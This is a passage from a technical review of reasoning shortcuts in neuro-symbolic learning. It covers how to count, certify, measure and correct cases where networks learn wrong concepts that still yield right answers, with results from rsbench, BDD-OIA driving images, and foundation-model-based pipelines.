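A short calculation reproduces these numbers. The network can put the three bits in six orders, and for each bit it can keep the value, flip it, always return 0, or always return 1. That makes 6 × 4³ = 384 possible maps. With all the data, AND allows any order but no flips, which leaves 6 maps. XOR also allows flipping any two bits, so each order has four versions, which leaves 24. A single XOR example excludes only half of the 384.

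The tool's main limitation is that it requires each learned bit to depend on just one true bit. Without this restriction, the formula would become far too large. For the two hazards in the driving rule, the restriction leaves one shortcut, the swap, while a network that processes the whole image has 26. The tool misses, for example, the shortcut in which the network reports a red light whenever there is any hazard. The count is therefore reliable only for a network that processes the parts of its input separately.

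Size is another problem. For tasks of practical interest, even with the restriction, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues recommend approximate counters, which return a number close to the true count with high probability. Takemura and colleagues point out that the method also has to go through every combination of true concepts. A task with 18 three-valued concepts has about 387 million combinations.

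### Certifying that there are none

An auditor often only needs to know whether a task has any shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues turn this into a constraint problem. Each kind of image has a variable for the network's output, whose possible values are the concept names, and each training label becomes a constraint. An answer set solver first checks that the intended assignment of concepts to images satisfies all the constraints, which catches mistakes in the rules. It then excludes that assignment and searches for another. If it finds none, the task is certified as free of shortcuts.

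In their first example, the images show the digits 0 to 3, and the training data contains only two sums, 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. If the network must give each digit a different name, eight ways of naming the digits fit both sums. Written as the names given to 0, 1, 2 and 3 in order, the correct one is 0123 and the seven incorrect ones are 0213, 3120, 3210, 1032, 1302, 2031 and 2301.

The other seven come from symmetries, which are swaps of names that leave every constraint satisfied. The two names within the first sum can be swapped, since 3 + 0 is also 3, and so can the two within the second. The pair of names in one sum can also be swapped with the pair in the other. Each swap can be made with or without the others, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings.

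Checking that no two concepts can be swapped without breaking a rule can still miss such symmetries. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task without shortcuts must pass this test, but they also give an example that passes and still has shortcuts. In it, three kinds of image stand for 0, 1 and 2. The rules require the second value to be one more than the first and the third to be one more than the second, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but shifting all three by one doesn't, so 120 and 201 satisfy the rules as well as 012.

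The table shows the results for eight tasks from rsbench. A network may give several outputs the same name in the third column but not in the fourth.

| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts with one name per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two digits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of digits from 0 to 4, four pairs | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Systems of digit equations | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 |
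| Geometric shapes (reduced version) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| Objects in 3D scenes | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA driving | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| Synthetic driving | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

Every search took about half a second or less, but each was capped at 10,000 solutions. For the last four tasks, the researchers used only two to eight invented examples instead of the full training data. More examples can only remove shortcuts, so the full datasets may have fewer shortcuts. Proving that no shortcut exists is harder in general than finding one, because the solver has to rule out every alternative. The only two proofs here are for tasks with four and five outputs, so these results don't show that certification works at the scale of a driving system.

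Both certificates also depend on the assumption that each output has its own name. In the second task, the training data contains 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network that reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3 gets all the sums right, as does one that reads them as 4, 1 and 2. Each network gives two different digits the same name. Takemura and colleagues' assumption is natural for the intended reading, but ordinary training doesn't force a network to respect it. An auditor should therefore also run the search without the assumption, which their method supports.

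A certificate covers only networks that process each image separately, and only if training succeeds. A network that fits the answers poorly can learn wrong concepts even on a task without shortcuts, so the trained network still needs testing.

### Measuring concepts on a labelled sample

The most direct test is to label the concepts in a sample of images and compare the labels with the network's output. The sample can be much smaller than a training set. If a network makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen images of red lights, its error rate on such images is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

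The choice of images matters as much as their number. A network that swaps red lights and pedestrians still gives the correct concepts for images that contain both or neither. Only images with exactly one of the two reveal the swap. If these are rare in the sample, concept accuracy can be high even though the network has reversed the two meanings.

A confusion matrix shows which mistakes a network makes, by counting how often it reads each true value as each possible value. Concept collapse, one of the measures in rsbench, summarises one aspect of the matrix:

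collapse = 1 − p/m

Here m is the number of possible values and p is how many of them the network uses at least once. Collapse is high when the network merges many true values into a few. The table compares three networks on 50 images of a 0 and 50 of a 1.

| What the network learned | Images of 0 read as 0 / as 1 | Images of 1 read as 0 / as 1 | Accuracy | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 50 / 0 | 0 / 50 | 100% | 0 |
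| 0 and 1 swapped | 0 / 50 | 50 / 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Everything is a 0 | 50 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 50% | 0.5 |

The swapped network gets every concept wrong but has the same collapse as the correct network. Its confusion matrix shows that it can tell the two digits apart but swaps their labels.

Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the XOR of four bits, with a separate classifier for each image. It got 99% of the answers right, but its concept accuracy was only 51%, with a collapse of 0.01. Flipping an even number of bits never changes the answer, so eight patterns of flips fit the data. Six of them flip exactly two of the four bits, which gives a concept accuracy of 50%.

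Another reason low collapse is weak evidence is that a value counts as used even if the network returns it only once. A network that classifies nearly every input as the same digit can therefore still have a collapse score close to 0.

### Results by architecture and task

Bortolotti and colleagues used these measures to compare five architectures on three tasks: the addition task with only even pairs and odd pairs, a puzzle about the shapes and colours of geometric figures, and a synthetic version of BDD-OIA with computer-generated traffic scenes. Each cell gives the F1 scores for answers and concepts (both from 0 to 100), followed by collapse.

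| System | Even or odd sums | Geometric figures | Synthetic driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 94 / 6 / 0.61 | 87 / 25 / 0.69 | 80 / 49 / 0.86 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 66 / 5 / 0.70 | 77 / 35 / 0.00 | 82 / 46 / 0.81 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 89 / 44 / 0.09 | 36 / 59 / 0.00 | 60 / 61 / 0.68 |
| Ordinary neural network | 57 / 7 / 0.29 | 72 / 33 / 0.17 | 93 / 44 / 0.43 |
| Network based on CLIP | 62 / 4 / 0.48 | 99 / 32 / 0.00 | 90 / 43 / 0.23 |

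CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Neither CLIP nor the ordinary network has named concepts, so the researchers used a method called TCAV to estimate concepts from the networks' internal values. They warn that TCAV can misjudge what such a network has learned. The concept bottleneck model had the best concept scores on all three tasks, but it was the only system that received some concept labels. The fairest comparison is therefore between the first two rows, where neither system is consistently better.

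No system scored above 61 for concepts, and answer scores predicted concept scores poorly. The system with the best answers scored 32 for concepts, while the one with the worst answers scored 59.

The collapse scores help explain the first column. Logic Tensor Networks had a collapse of 0.70, so they used only three of the ten digit names. The training sums allow this. For example, a network can read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 3, 5, 7, 3 and 5. It then computes 0 + 6 as 3 + 3 and 4 + 8 as 7 + 5. It can read the odd digits using the same three names.

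For the driving task, the researchers also changed the rules after training to let the car cross a red light in an emergency. DeepProbLog's answer score fell from 80 to 62, and Logic Tensor Networks' fell from 82 to 72. This kind of test needs the correct answers under the new rule but no concept labels. It can reveal that a model confuses two concepts only if the new rule treats them differently, as an emergency rule does with red lights and pedestrians.

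### Averages hide the worst concepts

A single concept score can hide large differences in how well a system learns individual values. Suppose a system learns to read digits from pairs labelled only with the larger of the two, and all ten digits are equally common. A network that reads every 9 as an 8 gives a wrong answer for the 19% of pairs that contain a 9. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 is wrong only for the 1% of pairs in which both digits are 0. Training therefore corrects mistakes about 9 much more strongly than mistakes about 0.

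Efthymia Tsamoura and colleagues found such imbalances between classes in 2025. In the example, the rule alone causes them, so balancing the data would not be enough to detect or prevent them. A system could answer 99% of the questions correctly and read 90% of the digits correctly without ever recognising a 0. For a safety-critical concept such as a pedestrian, an auditor needs a separate error rate and enough labelled examples to estimate it.

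### Comparing several networks

If there are no concept labels, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues suggest training several networks until they all answer well, then comparing their concepts. When a task has no shortcuts, networks that fit the answers perfectly must agree on the concepts. If they disagree, more than one interpretation of the concepts fits the answers, and the concepts on which the networks differ are ambiguous.

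One way to measure disagreement is to average the networks' predictions and calculate the entropy of the result, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If half the networks are certain that an image shows a red light and half are certain that it doesn't, the average is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no concept. If all the networks are certain of the same answer, the entropy is 0. Entropy also rises when individual networks are unsure, so it helps to check their separate predictions.

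Agreement between networks doesn't prove that their concepts are correct. For the XOR of two bits with a shared classifier, two ways of reading the bits fit the data. If each of five networks learned one of them at random, all five would agree in one case out of 16. Real networks are less independent because they share an architecture, data and training method, so they may all learn the same shortcut. In the task where the first two digits must add up to the third, all five would probably learn to read every image as 0.

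### Why independent concepts hide doubt

Ideally, a single system would show which of its concepts are ambiguous. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) calls a system aware of its shortcuts if it is confident about the concepts that the answers determine and unsure about the others. The paper found that existing systems are usually confident about both kinds of concept.

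One reason is that many systems treat the concepts as independent once the input is known. Suppose the input shows a 1 and a 0, and the label gives their XOR, which is 1. The readings (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit, so an aware system should give each a probability of 0.5. Each bit then has a probability of 0.5 of being a 1. But a system that treats the bits as independent has to multiply these probabilities:

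| Reading | XOR | Aware system | Independent bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The independent system gives half of its probability to readings with the wrong answer, so its loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, compared with 0 for the aware system. It can reach 0 only by giving all its probability to one reading, so training penalizes uncertainty between readings. According to Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, Emile van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that independence prevents this kind of awareness for most inference layers.

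Some doubt is still possible, as when a driving system is certain of a red light but unsure about a pedestrian.

### Ensembles and diffusion models

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues propose bears, a method that replaces the single concept extractor with an ensemble. Each member treats the concepts as independent, but the concepts can be dependent in the average of the members' distributions. In the XOR example, one member can assign probability 1 to (1, 0) and another can assign probability 1 to (0, 1). Their average gives each of these readings a probability of 0.5 and the other two 0, so the answer is still certain. The average has to be taken over complete readings, because averaging the probabilities of each bit first and then multiplying them would give all four readings a probability of 0.25 again.

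Several members of an ordinary ensemble might learn the same shortcut. The training objective in bears therefore rewards members for differing from the average and for spreading their own predictions, while the usual loss keeps their answers correct. In the driving task, one member might label both pedestrians and red lights as red lights, and another might label both as pedestrians. If the rules and data determine what a green light is, the members will label green lights the same way. The average is then confident about green lights and unsure about the other two concepts.

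The ensemble's uncertainty about its concepts can be well calibrated without making them more useful. Suppose half of the images show only a pedestrian, half show only a red light, and the ensemble always gives `pedestrian` a probability of 0.5. That probability is calibrated, because half of the images do show a pedestrian, but it doesn't distinguish the two kinds of image. A network that confidently swaps the two concepts would be wrong on every image.

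Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues report that bears improved awareness for three architectures on four datasets, and improved it more than existing methods for estimating uncertainty did. Ensembles of 5 to 10 members were enough in practice, but this still requires training 5 to 10 concept extractors.

Van Krieken and colleagues developed neuro-symbolic diffusion models, which need only one network. The model starts with every concept masked, so that its value is unknown, and fills in the values over several steps. Each step treats the concepts as independent of one another, given the values already filled in. In the XOR example, the model might first set the left bit to 1 or 0, each with probability 0.5. It can then give the right bit the opposite value with certainty, so the two correct readings again have a probability of 0.5 each.

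Because each step uses independent concepts, the model can reuse the fast inference methods designed for them. Its training objective has one part for filling in concepts, one for filling in answers and one that rewards spreading probability over the concepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues report that it matches or improves on BEARS in both calibration and concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

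Marra, Genevès and colleagues object to treating these problems as a general weakness of neuro-symbolic AI, because the results apply only to systems that assume concepts are independent, and that assumption is a modelling choice. Markov logic and its neural extensions, for instance, represent dependencies between concepts directly. In the XOR example, the network could select one of the four possible pairs of bit values instead of predicting each bit separately.

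They are right about what the languages can express, but designers often assume independence to keep inference fast. Without that assumption, a network that chooses among complete readings of 20 bits needs more than a million outputs. Dropping the assumption also does not by itself make a system express uncertainty. A model with dependent concepts can reach zero loss on the XOR example by splitting its probability between the two readings or by giving all of it to the wrong one. This is why both bears and the diffusion models include a term that rewards uncertainty. Even then, an ensemble can be confidently wrong if none of its members finds the correct reading. Low confidence is therefore a useful warning, but concepts predicted with high confidence still have to be checked against labels.

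## Correcting wrong concepts

A reasoning shortcut can survive training only if the rules allow it, the training examples don't contradict it, the training objective doesn't penalise it and the concept extractor can represent it. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues derived these four conditions from the formula that counts shortcuts, and designers can target any of them. Remedies that use concept labels have worked best, but even these have performed poorly on real driving images.

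### Changing the rules

An expert can sometimes remove an ambiguity by adding a rule. For the driving task, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues suggest the rule that a light is never red and green at once. A network that swaps red lights and pedestrians would break this rule on an image with a pedestrian and a green light, because it would report both a red and a green light.

The new rule works only if the training data includes pedestrians at green lights and the network already recognises green lights. The driving rule doesn't require the network to recognise them, so the network could satisfy the new rule by never reporting a green light. Even a network that recognises green lights perfectly could report every hazard as a pedestrian and still satisfy both rules. Marra, Genevès and colleagues point out that constraints narrow a concept's possible meanings but need not single out the intended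 one.

A solver can check whether the added constraints rule out every alternative reading. Takemura and colleagues combine their search for shortcuts with a repair procedure that adds constraints until no alternative is left. In their example with 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3, eight ways of naming the digits satisfy both sums. Adding 0 + 1 = 1 leaves two, and also adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct one.

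Adding rules requires no labelled concepts, but it takes expertise, and some tasks don't allow it. For example, adding a rule to addition would turn it into a different operation. A less strict option is to specify how concepts usually relate. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) builds such knowledge into the concept probabilities and still trains only on the answers.

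Designers can also train one concept extractor on several tasks. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues proved that such joint training has the same deterministic solutions as training on a single task that combines all the rules, so a reading must give correct answers in every task. For the training set with 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, which 60 readings fit, the table shows how many remain with additional labels.

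| Labels for each pair | Readings of 4 and 5 | Readings of 3 and 2 | Readings of all four digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is greater | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Sum and product | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The comparison rules out reading 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6, because 1 is not greater than 4, but it allows 1, 4, 3 and 6. The products 20 and 6 do better. Combined with the sums, they determine the digits in each pair, since only 4 and 5 have a sum of 9 and a product of 20, and only 2 and 3 have a sum of 5 and a product of 6. They don't determine the order within each pair. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues conclude that the products leave only the intended reading, but a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets the sum and the product right. The comparison determines the order, so the three labels together leave no shortcut.

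Sums and products can be enough without the comparison if the pairs share digits, as in the experiment that paired 0 with 1, 0 with 2, and 1 with 3.

For the driving task, a second label could record whether an ambulance may proceed, given that it can cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians. For a network that processes the whole image, this cuts the number of maps that fit the labels from 27 to 4. The three remaining shortcuts differ from the correct map only in whether they report a red light when someone is crossing, and both vehicles must stop then anyway. This approach requires a second set of labels, and someone has to think of a task that separates the right concepts.

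### Widening the range of training examples

Some shortcuts exist only because the data lacks certain combinations. More varied examples remove these, but not shortcuts such as the swap of red lights and pedestrians, which comes from a symmetric rule.

Takemura and Inoue tested how much adding a few more sums helps. They started with 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, which leave two shortcuts. In theory, adding 0 + 2 = 2 removes both, because it fixes the value of the 2 and therefore the values of the 3 and the 4. The table shows how many individual digits each system read correctly.

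| System | Four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-based method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| NeurASP, with every digit pair listed | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| NeurASP, with the ordinary addition rule | 41.0% | 41.1% | 99.5% |
| Semantic loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

About 41% of the test images show a 0 or a 1, so a score of 41% is consistent with a network that has learned one of the two shortcuts, both of which misread every 2, 3 and 4. With 0 + 2 in the data, no shortcut remains, so the low scores in the last two columns must mean that training failed to fit the sums. Training lasted only five passes over the data, and DeepProbLog has learned digits from similarly small sets of pairs elsewhere.

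Takemura and Inoue's own matrix-based method writes a logic program as a matrix with a row for each rule and a column for each statement and each negated statement. In what they call one-to-one grounding, every statement about the images, such as "the first shows a 2 and the second a 3", gets its own value from the network. Multiplying the matrix by these values gives the degree to which each rule's conditions hold, and the loss compares the resulting conclusions with the labels. Constraints use an extra symbol that must stay false. In their worked example, the constraint for a sum of 5 makes this symbol true unless the network reads a 2 followed by a 3.

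Such a constraint specifies the digits directly, so it is closer to a concept label than to the rule of addition. The constraint can't be essential, though, because NeurASP did equally well with the ordinary addition rule once the data was varied enough.

In another test, the network had labels for every digit except 6, plus a rule that if an image turned upside down shows a 9, the image shows a 6. A network can satisfy this rule without learning what a 6 looks like, by never reporting a 9 for an upside-down image. DeepProbLog, NeurASP and the semantic loss mostly did that, and recognised none of the 6s. The matrix-based method recognised 92.3% of them, and DeepStochLog, a relative of DeepProbLog based on probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7%. On a second collection of handwritten digits, these rates fell to 42.4% and 56.6%. NeurASP's failure shows that one-to-one grounding, which it also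 uses, is not enough by itself. All the tests used digits.

### Changing the training objective

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in some training images and penalise the network for predicting them incorrectly. However, if a network processes the whole image, a label for one combination of concepts need not affect its predictions for another. Excluding every shortcut can therefore require labels for every combination, and twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations.

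Reconstruction needs no labels. It adds a decoder, a second network that must redraw the image from the concepts and some variables for style, such as the slant of the handwriting. If the concept extractor reads both 2 and 5 as 4, the concepts don't determine which digit to draw. Reconstruction therefore excludes shortcuts that merge concepts, provided the style variables don't reveal the digit. Of the 59 shortcuts for the two sums 9 and 5, 24 merge digits. The other 35 give every digit a different name but get at least two names wrong, and reconstruction doesn't exclude any of them.

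Marconato, Vergari and colleagues give formulas for the effect of both remedies. Applied to the driving rule, with a network that processes the whole image, they give these counts:

| Training objective | Maps that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 3³ = 27 | 26 |
| Answers and reconstruction | 3! = 6 | 5 |
| Answers, and concept labels for images with only a red light | 3² = 9 | 8 |
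| Answers, reconstruction and those labels | 2! = 2 | 1 |
| Answers, and concept labels for all three kinds of "stop" image | 1 | 0 |

A street scene is harder to redraw than a digit because the decoder would have to separate a pedestrian from the background. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues expect this to require extra information, such as outlines of the objects.

Contrastive learning also discourages merging and is easier to train. It alters an image slightly, for instance by shifting it, and rewards the network for assigning the same concepts to the altered copies and different concepts to other images. The method isn't guaranteed to work. Some of the other images will show the same digit and should get the same concepts. The alterations also have to preserve the image's meaning, and turning a 6 upside down makes it look like a 9.

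An entropy term rewards the network for using all concept values equally often across a batch of images. This takes almost no computation and discourages the network from reading every digit as 0. However, it doesn't discourage swapping two digits, because the network still uses all the values. The term also penalizes correct predictions for rare concepts. If 2% of images show a pedestrian, a perfect network gets a penalty of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one that reports a pedestrian in half the images gets none.

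Smoothing keeps the network from becoming fully certain of any reading. This rules out deterministic shortcuts but not those that mix several readings. Smoothing also works against concept labels and reconstruction, which both require definite concepts.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, compared several of these remedies on the addition task with 16 pairs of digits, each with two even or two odd digits. In theory, labels for 4 and 9 are enough to identify all the digits in these pairs, because the even and odd digits each have six possible readings, and fixing one digit in each group determines the rest. The table gives F1 scores for the concepts, from 0 to 100.

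| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstruction | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Entropy | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| Entropy and labels | 96 | 31 | 98 |
| Reconstruction, entropy and labels | 98 | 35 | 95 |

The labels alone helped little, even though they rule out every shortcut. In most of the unsuccessful runs, the network used only about three of the ten digit names, and the entropy term seems to have helped it escape that state. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023. In Logic Tensor Networks, they also had to give the labels a very low weight because the labels interfered with the rest of the training. Ruling out every shortcut therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find the correct concepts.

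### Prototypes from a few labelled examples

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's own remedy needs as little as one labelled image per concept. The network turns every image into a vector, and the average vector of a concept's labelled images becomes its prototype. The probability that image x shows concept c depends on the squared distance d² between the image's vector and each prototype:

p(c | x) = exp(−d²(x, c)) / Σ exp(−d²(x, c′)), summed over all alternatives c′

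With two alternatives at squared distances of 1 and 3, the nearer one gets a probability of 0.88.

Prototypes also make the rules' correction for each concept proportional to the probability the network already gives it, so the rules can't easily make the network label an image as something it doesn't resemble. In one example, the network's predictions for an image of a dog violate a rule about animals. The corrections have a size of about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat", 0.25 for "duck" and 0.0005 for "shark". In an ordinary network with the semantic loss, all four would be about 1.0.

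On the 16 pairs of digits, using one labelled image per digit as a prototype raised the concept scores to 96 for DeepProbLog, 98 for the semantic loss and 95 for Logic Tensor Networks. Pretraining ordinary networks on the same ten images and more than 150 altered copies gave only 55, 42 and 39. On the puzzle with geometric figures, however, pretraining did almost as well as prototypes (91 against 94 for DeepProbLog), so most of the gain there came from having labelled examples at all.

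Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one labelled example per concept can exclude as many deterministic shortcuts as labelling every image. The proof assumes that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype, which is plausible for digits and coloured shapes but much less so for "obstacle on the left". On the geometric figures, DeepProbLog's score fell from 94 to 65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 42 when two had none.

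*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prototypes but replaces the rule-based loss. Before training, a solver lists concept readings that satisfy the rules. For each training example, the paper's system, Soft-PNet, selects readings that fit the answer, weights them by how well they match the prototypes, and trains the network on the weighted average. It occasionally tries replacing a reading with another that also fits. The resulting soft labels resemble those in EM-NeSy, but a labelled example of each concept influences them from the start. The table compares Soft-PNet's concept accuracy with that of two other methods. One of them, soft grounding (Zenan Li and colleagues, 2023), keeps a single fitting reading for each example and uses the network's own predictions to choose it.

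| Task | Soft grounding (no prototypes) | Prototypes with the semantic loss | Soft-PNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 27.3% | 85.4% | 96.4% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku boards | 31.8% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Geometric figures | not applicable | 91.5% | 90.3% |

Without its prototypes, Soft-PNet still read 90.0% of the Sudoku digits correctly, but its F1 score for judging whole boards fell from 88.5 to 32.0. Its lead on the first task may not mean much, because prototypes with the semantic loss reached 98% in Andolfi and Giunchiglia's tests and varied by 17 points between runs in these experiments. The clearer benefit is convenience, since designers don't need a differentiable loss for each task and training on Sudoku took half as long. But they do need a representative list of solutions, which can be hard to produce for large problems. Soft-PNet has not yet been tried on driving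 images.

### Changing the concept extractor

If an input contains several objects, the extractor can process each one separately. A network that receives only the left image cannot use it to determine the right digit, which rules out a very large number of shortcuts. When the task is to add two digits and the data include all pairs, this removes every shortcut, both in theory and in experiments by Marconato, Vergari and colleagues. It also makes training easier, because one classifier learns from every object.

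Separate processing would also fix the driving example. One classifier would see only the part of the image with the traffic light, and another only the part with the road. Scenes without hazards would teach both to report nothing, and scenes with a single hazard would teach the responsible classifier to report it, so no shortcut would remain. The traffic light has to be located first, which an object detector can do, but its mistakes then become part of the training data. Separate processing doesn't help with several properties of one object, such as its shape and colour. It also can't make up for missing combinations. All the systems that misread the 16 pairs of digits already read each image separately.

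### Results on driving images

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tried two remedies on BDD-OIA, the dataset of real dashcam images with 21 concepts. The table gives F1 scores for DeepProbLog.

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions, with entropy | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Actions and concept labels, with entropy | 68.3 | 61.7 |
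| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The concept score stays near 60 even with concept labels for all 16,000 training images, 336,000 labels in total. Training on the actions and rules as well raised this score by only 0.2 points, so shortcuts are probably not the main obstacle at this stage. Some labels are wrong, and some concepts are rare. The left-turn lane concept, for example, occurs only 154 times in the dataset.

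Prototypes did not solve the problem either. With 126 labelled images, Andolfi and Giunchiglia raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 8 to 16, with a standard deviation of 15 between runs. Concept collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the network distinguished more situations but still named most of them wrongly. Their baseline of 8 is far below the 39.4 in the table, so the two experiments' scores are not comparable. According to Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, no remedy tested on these images has prevented all shortcuts. Reconstruction, contrastive learning and joint training on several tasks have not yet been tested on these images.

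### Choosing which concepts to label

Active learning reduces the number of labels by asking a person to label only the examples that would help most. With the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, labelling a 4 reduces the 60 readings to six. Labelling a 5 next would add no information, because the first sum already determines it. Labelling a 2 or a 3 instead would leave only the correct reading.

To choose which examples to label, the system has to identify the concepts that are still ambiguous. The uncertainty of an ordinary neuro-symbolic system is unreliable for this, since such systems are often confident about wrong concepts. Disagreement within an ensemble such as bears is more useful. After someone has labelled the 4, the ensemble's members would agree about the 5 but still disagree about the 2 and the 3. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues report that choosing labels this way corrects shortcuts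 with fewer labels than using DeepProbLog's own uncertainty. Active learning can still miss a mistake that all the members share, so an auditor should also label some randomly chosen examples.

### Renaming concepts after training

If a network has only mixed up the names of its concepts, a designer can correct them without retraining. A small labelled sample shows which true concept each output corresponds to. If the network labels every 2 as a 4, every 3 as a 1, every 4 as a 3 and every 5 as a 6, four corrections are enough.

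Renaming works only if the network has kept the concepts apart. If it classifies both 2 and 5 as 4, no new name for that output can separate them. Of the 59 shortcuts for the two sums, renaming can repair the 35 that give each digit its own name. These are exactly the shortcuts that reconstruction does not rule out, so the two remedies complement each other. Contrastive learning also complements renaming when it keeps the concepts from merging. If the system has learned its rules too, the designer has to rename the concepts in the rules as well.

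### From symptom to remedy

Not every confusion needs correcting. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues note that a car may not need to know what kind of obstacle is on the road, but must distinguish pedestrians from red lights. For the confusions that matter, the symptom suggests where to start:

| Symptom | First remedy | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on the training data | Better training, before any remedy for shortcuts | Runs that get stuck on a few concept values |
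| Many concepts merged into a few | Entropy, contrastive learning or reconstruction, then renaming | Rare concepts, which the entropy term distorts |
| Two concepts swapped but kept apart | Renaming, or a second task that treats them differently | Images that show only one of the two |
| Concepts of different objects mixed up | Separate processing of each object | Mistakes by the object detector |
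| Shortcuts that depend on missing combinations | Examples of those combinations | Ambiguities that come from the rules themselves |
| High confidence in wrong concepts | An ensemble or diffusion model, then labels for the doubtful concepts | Mistakes that all members share |
| Failure under new rules | Labels or prototypes for the safety-critical concepts | Concepts whose images look very different from each other |

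## Language models as the source of concepts and rules

Concept labels are the most dependable remedy for shortcuts, but people have to supply them. A large pretrained model, or foundation model, may already be able to recognise a concept such as a red light. Foundation models learn from huge collections of text and images before anyone chooses a task for them. Users then direct them with a written instruction, or prompt. Foundation models that accept images as well as text are called vision-language models.

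A foundation model can replace the trained concept extractor and pass its concepts to a human-written program. It can also write the rules or the program for a solver to run, or propose proofs for a formal checker to accept or reject. A symbol can have the wrong meaning in any of these designs, but the error arises in a different place in each.

### Prompting instead of training

Vieira, a system built on Scallop, lets a logic program call a foundation model as if it were a table of facts. According to the survey *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025), Vieira supports 12 models, including GPT and CLIP. For the driving task, a designer would write the stopping rule and, instead of training a network, let a vision-language model decide whether `pedestrian` holds for an image.

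Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* that this makes much neuro-symbolic training unnecessary. They compared two trained systems, Scallop and ISED, with prompted models whose output went to a symbolic program. The table shows the share of correct answers. The last column gives results for the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which have 3 and 72 billion parameters.

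| Task | Best trained system | Best prompted model | Qwen, smallest → largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 97.5% | 86.0% | 7.5% → 79.0% |
| Handwritten arithmetic expression | 96.6% | 71.0% | 1.5% → 25.0% |
| Family relations in a short text | 40.0% | 79.0% | 56.0% → 79.0% |
| Questions about geometric objects | 75.0% | 90.0% | 25.0% → 90.0% |
| Leaf species | 82.3% | 50.9% | 21.5% → 39.0% |

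Prompting scored higher on only two of the five tasks, so the argument depends largely on the trend in the last column. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well have narrowed the remaining gaps. Small errors also add up in these tasks. An accuracy of 86% on five-digit sums corresponds to about 97% on single digits, compared with 99.5% for the trained network.

Stein and colleagues also found that faint noise in the images hurt the trained networks more, which they attribute to overfitting. In a conference version of the work, *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models* (2025), Stein, Naik and colleagues report that on digit sums the trained network stayed ahead at low noise and fell behind only as the noise increased.

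The case for keeping the program is stronger. When Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the family relations and a program combined them, accuracy stayed high as the questions required more steps. The same model did worse when it did the reasoning itself in writing. Stein and colleagues therefore want to keep the symbolic part and drop the training. They accept that training still makes sense in specialised domains that pretraining data barely covers, and where only a small model will fit.

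### Symbol hallucination

Part of the trained systems' advantage came from wrong concepts. In the leaf task, the program identifies the species from the leaf's edge, shape and texture. For one leaf, Gemini predicted a smooth edge and the Scallop network predicted a finely toothed one. The toothed edge led to the right species, although teeth are hard to see in the image. Stein and colleagues use the term "symbol hallucination" for predicted symbols that don't appear to be present in the input but lead to the correct answer.

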